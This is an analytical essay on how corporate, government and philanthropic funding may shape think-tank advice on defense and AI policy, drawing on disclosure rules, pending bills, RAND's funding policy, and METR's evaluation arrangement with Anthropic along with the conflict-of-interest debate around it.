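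Nonprofits became more likely to comment on the same rules as their corporate donors. In a typical year, a given company and nonprofit had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule. A gift in that year or the year before raised the chance by 0.133 percentage points, an increase of 76%. This estimate compares each pair with itself over time, so it doesn't simply reflect constant shared interests, such as those of a drug company and a health charity. The increase was still 46% after also accounting for how active each organization was in each year. In that stricter test, gifts made in the year after the comments had no such link.

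The evidence that gifts changed the content of comments is weaker. Bertrand and colleagues used software to compare the wording of nonprofits' and companies' comments. After a gift, the two comments were more similar by 4.7% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much similarity normally varies. When the researchers compared the same pair over time, the increase was 6.1%, but it was statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. Gifts did not make the comments more or less similar in how negative they were. The gifts seem to have had more effect on whether nonprofits commented than on what they said.

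A company seems to have benefited when a recent grantee also commented on a rule. The agency's written explanation of the final rule was about 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment, and agencies that regularly name commenters cited the company 33% more often. Lobbying didn't explain these results, although the researchers could only estimate how much each company spent on lobbying each agency.

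These numbers may not apply to defense think tanks. Nonprofits that do research or policy work commented more than average, but gifts appeared to have less effect on whether they commented, though this difference in effect was marginally significant at best. The study also covers only corporate foundations, because direct gifts from companies are too hard to trace. A corporate partnership at CNAS could work differently from a foundation grant to a local charity.

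### Do donors just follow agreement?

There is good evidence that some donors choose people who already agree with them. Bertrand and colleagues describe a leaked 1994 budget from the oil company Mobil's foundation, which listed the "Benefits to Mobil" of most grants. One went to a marine research station in Bermuda where a scientist's findings were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities," so Mobil had no need to change them. In an earlier paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand and three of the same colleagues estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That estimate is about why companies give, so it could be right even if recipients never change their views.

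Prior agreement between funders and think tanks could explain all of the Ukraine results. It could also explain much of what *Hall of Mirrors* found, if companies give to a nonprofit at the time when it agrees with them about an upcoming rule. Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies can usually target gifts so precisely. But they note that large companies employ people in Washington to follow agencies every day, so some probably can.

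Some analysts say they dropped topics to protect their funding, a funder's intervention ended one project, and a defense ministry official saw grants as a way to quiet potential critics. Funders' tendency to support groups that already agree with them is a poor explanation for these cases. Some nonprofits outside defense have also changed position after a gift. The American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after a $1 million donation from the Coca-Cola Foundation it described the evidence as "unclear." The timing could be a coincidence, but the academy clearly did not share Coca-Cola's position before the donation.

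Donors' money would still affect policy even if they only funded people who already agreed with them and no one changed what they wrote. An official who reads five reports in favor of a weapon may take them as five independent judgments, without knowing that the weapon's manufacturer helped pay for all five. Bertrand and colleagues similarly argue that regulators can misread a nonprofit's decision to comment if they don't know who funds the nonprofit.

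Researchers could apply the same before-and-after method to AI policy, since US agencies also ask for public comments on AI. They would need to know when each AI company gave money to each think tank, but tax filings show this only for gifts made through corporate foundations.

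## What must think tanks disclose, and what would make their AI safety advice independent?

US think tanks file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that anyone can read. It gives the broad sources of their revenue, such as the share from contributions, but the public version doesn't name the donors. Congress has a separate disclosure rule for people who testify at House hearings, but it leaves out most company money.

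### The rules for witnesses

The House, unlike the Senate, asks nongovernmental witnesses to fill in a Truth in Testimony form. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), witnesses must list any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government payments related to the hearing that they or the organization they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also disclose whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organization with an interest in the subject. The rule does not mention gifts from companies, so a CNAS scholar testifying about bombers would have to report a related Air Force contract but not a donation from Northrop Grumman.

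Some witnesses disclose more than the rule requires. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute listed funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics when he testified in October 2023 about Replicator, a Pentagon program to develop swarms of autonomous drones. Many others ignore the form, according to the Quincy Institute. Witnesses can also state that they represent only themselves, which lets them leave out their employer's funding. The watchdog group POGO reviewed forms from three House committees for *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* and found gaps even in the disclosure of foreign government money, which the rule does cover.

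The Quincy Institute examined think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee from 2021 to 2024. It found that 79% came from organizations that take money from top Pentagon contractors, and 34% from organizations that name no donors. These figures add up to more than 100%, so either some think tanks are in both groups or the 79% covers only think tanks with known donors. Both explanations are plausible, and the American Enterprise Institute is in both groups. If the second explanation is correct, the 79% amounts to about 52% of all the witnesses.

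Quincy wants Congress to make every nonprofit that tries to influence policy name its corporate and government donors above $10,000, with civil penalties for those that refuse. It also wants the Senate to adopt a witness form, and both chambers to penalize witnesses who file grossly incomplete forms. Because the $10,000 rule would not apply to individuals or foundations, it would not cover Quincy's own donors, the General Atomics chief executive's personal gift to CNAS, or anything from Coefficient Giving.

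### Bills in Congress

The bills now before Congress are about foreign money. The House Ways and Means Committee approved the *Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026) on July 22, 2026, and reported it to the House on August 27. According to the accounting firm EY's *House Ways and Means Committee advances legislation on exempt-organization transparency* (2026), nonprofits above a certain size would have to report their total contributions from foreign nationals, with separate totals for each "foreign country of concern," but would not have to name the donors.

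The *Think Tank and Nonprofit Foreign Influence Disclosure Act* (2025) would require charities to report gifts above $10,000 from foreign governments and political parties. It has been in committee since June 2025, according to BillTrack50, a legislation database. Two Senate bills would amend the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who lobby for foreign governments to register. The *Foreign Registration Obligations for Nonprofit Transparency Act* (2025) would treat some nonprofits with money from countries of concern as foreign agents. The *Preventing Adversary Influence, Disinformation, and Obscured Foreign Financing Act of 2025* (2026), which would change the law's exemptions, left committee in July 2026. A think tank could comply with all of these bills without disclosing funding from Lockheed Martin or Google.

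### The case for donor privacy

The main argument against compulsory disclosure is that it exposes donors to retaliation. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining a civil rights group's membership lists because members identified in the past had lost jobs and faced threats. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to name their largest donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential.

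Politicians can also misuse disclosure laws. The Quincy Institute, which favors more disclosure, objects that members of Congress had no evidence that China directed the work of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, when they accused it of acting as a Chinese agent. Disclosure might also discourage a company from funding criticism of the Pentagon if officials deciding on its next contract could look up who paid for the report.

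These worries are more serious for individuals than for companies and governments. The Brookings Institution lets some individuals and foundations stay anonymous but never companies or governments, and a disclosure law could do the same. But a defense executive could then donate anonymously as an individual. Congress could address that by requiring disclosure of donations from senior executives and major shareholders of federal contractors, though some of them would no doubt have privacy objections too.

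### Who paid for this report?

Even a complete donor list seldom shows who paid for which report. CNAS gave readers that information for a November 2025 report on AI risk, but the B-21 report did not include it. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) thank Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, in the acknowledgments of *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a $156,770 grant to improve how the government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI. Readers can therefore see that a group worried about AI catastrophes funded work that recommends more money for federal AI testing and a plan for making tests mandatory if voluntary ones prove inadequate.

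The acknowledgments leave out other interested parties. Egan and colleagues cite the enormous AI investments of Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and mandatory tests could cover those companies' models. All four were on CNAS's donor list for fiscal 2020. There is no sign that they funded this report directly, though they may have contributed through general support. A fuller note would give the size of the project grant and name any recent donor with a direct stake in the recommendations.

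A transparent think tank would also disclose whether a funder saw a draft. According to the Quincy Institute, the Emirati ambassador and at least one other donor reviewed the Atlantic Council's Iran report, and the author accepted some of the ambassador's smaller changes but kept her main argument. The Atlantic Council could have disclosed the review and the resulting changes in two sentences.

A donor list would not show pressure from the Pentagon either. The Pentagon suspended its participation in think tank events in 2025 (Axios, *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy*). In February 2026, it ended officer fellowships at CSIS, Brookings, the Atlantic Council and other institutions (The Washington Times, 2026).

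### Refusing the money

RAND refuses money from Pentagon suppliers but accepts it from the Pentagon. According to its *How We're Funded* page, RAND had $469.7 million in revenue in fiscal 2025, of which only $2.9 million came from the private sector and about $185 million, or 39%, came from the Army, the Air Force, the office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies. The policy protects RAND when it writes about a contractor's bomber, but RAND is still writing about one of its funders when it assesses the Air Force's plan to buy that bomber.

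RAND's rule also doesn't exclude money connected to AI companies. Microsoft's Dutch business is a RAND client. RAND's donors include Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and invested early in Anthropic, and a charitable fund that gave on Coefficient Giving's recommendation.

Rob Bluey, a vice president of the Heritage Foundation, told the Quincy Institute that refusing defense industry money avoids "even the perception of influence." But Heritage does not publish the names of its corporate donors, so outsiders cannot check whether it refuses that money.

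A think tank applying such a rule to AI would have to turn down money from companies that build AI models, make chips or rent out computing power. CNAS or CSIS would lose a lot of general support and would probably depend more on foundations and the government, which have their own views on AI.

### A right to publish

A think tank can also take a donor's money under a contract that lets researchers publish whatever they find. AI companies have started to accept similar terms from outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

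METR published its first results under this arrangement in November, including a disagreement with its host that a company with a veto could have blocked. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

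According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the material could help other AI developers. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about them, the company declined to hand the material over. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted on the company's behalf that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

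Think tanks could adopt the better parts of this arrangement. CNAS's gift letters already give it control over its publications, but that includes the freedom not to publish, and the UAE paid CNAS for a private study. A stricter contract would commit the think tank to publishing any policy study a donor pays for, with a list of the changes the donor asked for. Redactions should rarely be necessary, because a study of drone exports or testing rules doesn't usually depend on a company's secrets.

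A right to publish would not end the self-censorship that some nuclear analysts admitted, though, because no contract can guarantee the next grant. METR has a similar problem with access. SE Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

### Which donors gain from AI safety rules?

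Knowing who paid for a report helps only if readers can work out what the funder wants. This is often difficult in AI policy, because weapons makers and AI companies can have opposite interests, and so can two AI companies. The table gives the likely effects of three common recommendations.

| Recommendation | Donors likely to gain | Donors likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI before deployment | Consultancies that run tests; large AI developers that can afford the cost more easily than startups | AI developers and weapons makers whose products would reach the military later |
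| Limit autonomous weapons | Makers of crewed aircraft; AI companies that already refuse such work | Makers of autonomous weapons, such as Anduril; AI companies willing to supply them |
| Restrict chip exports to China | US AI developers that compete with Chinese ones | Chipmakers such as NVIDIA; makers of chip equipment such as Applied Materials |

Some donors have interests on both sides of a policy question. Northrop Grumman builds drones as well as the B-21 bomber, so a limit on autonomous weapons could hurt one part of the company and help another. Traditional weapons makers have little direct stake in chip exports, so their money is a weaker reason to distrust a think tank's advice on that subject than money from NVIDIA or an AI developer.

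An AI company may have reason to pay for advice that favors regulation, as Anthropic's position shows. Anthropic lost Pentagon work after seeking contract terms against fully autonomous lethal weapons, and a legal limit would bind its competitors too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) that supports AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. He may sincerely want such rules, and his company may also profit from them. A think tank funded by Anthropic would therefore have a conflict of interest when it recommended limits on autonomous weapons, as would one funded by Anduril when it opposed them.

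### Money from AI safety donors

CNAS now gets more for its AI work from one safety-minded funder, Coefficient Giving, than it is known to get from all Pentagon contractors for all its work. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $5,149,398 over three years for CNAS's work on AI policy. The award dates from July 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, pays for many of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. It also lists a second grant to CNAS of $8,324,325 over three years.

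| Source of CNAS funding | Average per year |
|---|---|
| First Coefficient Giving grant | $1.72 million |
| Second Coefficient Giving grant | $2.77 million |
| All known Pentagon contractors, 2019–2023 | $1.33 million |
| All known Pentagon contractors, 2024 | $1.42 million |

The second grant is worth nearly twice as much per year as contractors' 2024 gifts. The real gap may be smaller because the contractor figures are minimums.

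Coefficient Giving doesn't sell weapons or AI, and it can fund work that companies have little reason to support. Open Philanthropy earlier recommended a $101,187 grant for a CNAS working group in which experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe would look for ways to prevent military AI from causing miscalculation and conflict. But the large grants are for specific projects and come from a donor with firm views about AI risk. A CNAS analyst who came to believe the risk was exaggerated would have a reason not to say so.

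In September 2026, critics began to argue that funding for AI safety really comes from the AI industry. Bass (2026), in a post on X, claimed that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that METR depends on organizations that this wealth supports. He concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll." Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar charge about groups that warn of AI's dangers.

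Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's AI models. Bass argues that METR cannot risk hurting Anthropic, and that alarm about AI helps Anthropic by creating hype and demand for regulation. His theory is also hard to test, because both a reassuring report and a frightening one would fit it.

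If Good Ventures owns a large stake in Anthropic, rules that hold back Chinese AI could increase the money available for its grants. One of the CNAS researchers who criticized chip sales to China joined through an initiative that Coefficient Giving backs. Such a stake would create a conflict of interest, though a fairly indirect one, and Coefficient Giving had been funding AI safety work for years before Anthropic's shares were worth billions.

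*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the case without Bass's accusations. It traces how staff and money move between AI companies, charities and 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, including METR. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees of AI companies have sold their shares. Those steps matter because they remove the chance of personal profit, but a charity still has an interest in the value of its endowment, and people keep friendships after changing jobs. METR has disclosed, in a passage that SE Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

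Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman also quotes, staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment." Think tanks could use the same test and publish the answer. For CNAS's chip export research, that would mean a few lines about Coefficient Giving's support, any Anthropic shares behind it, and the chip companies on CNAS's donor list that would prefer the opposite advice.
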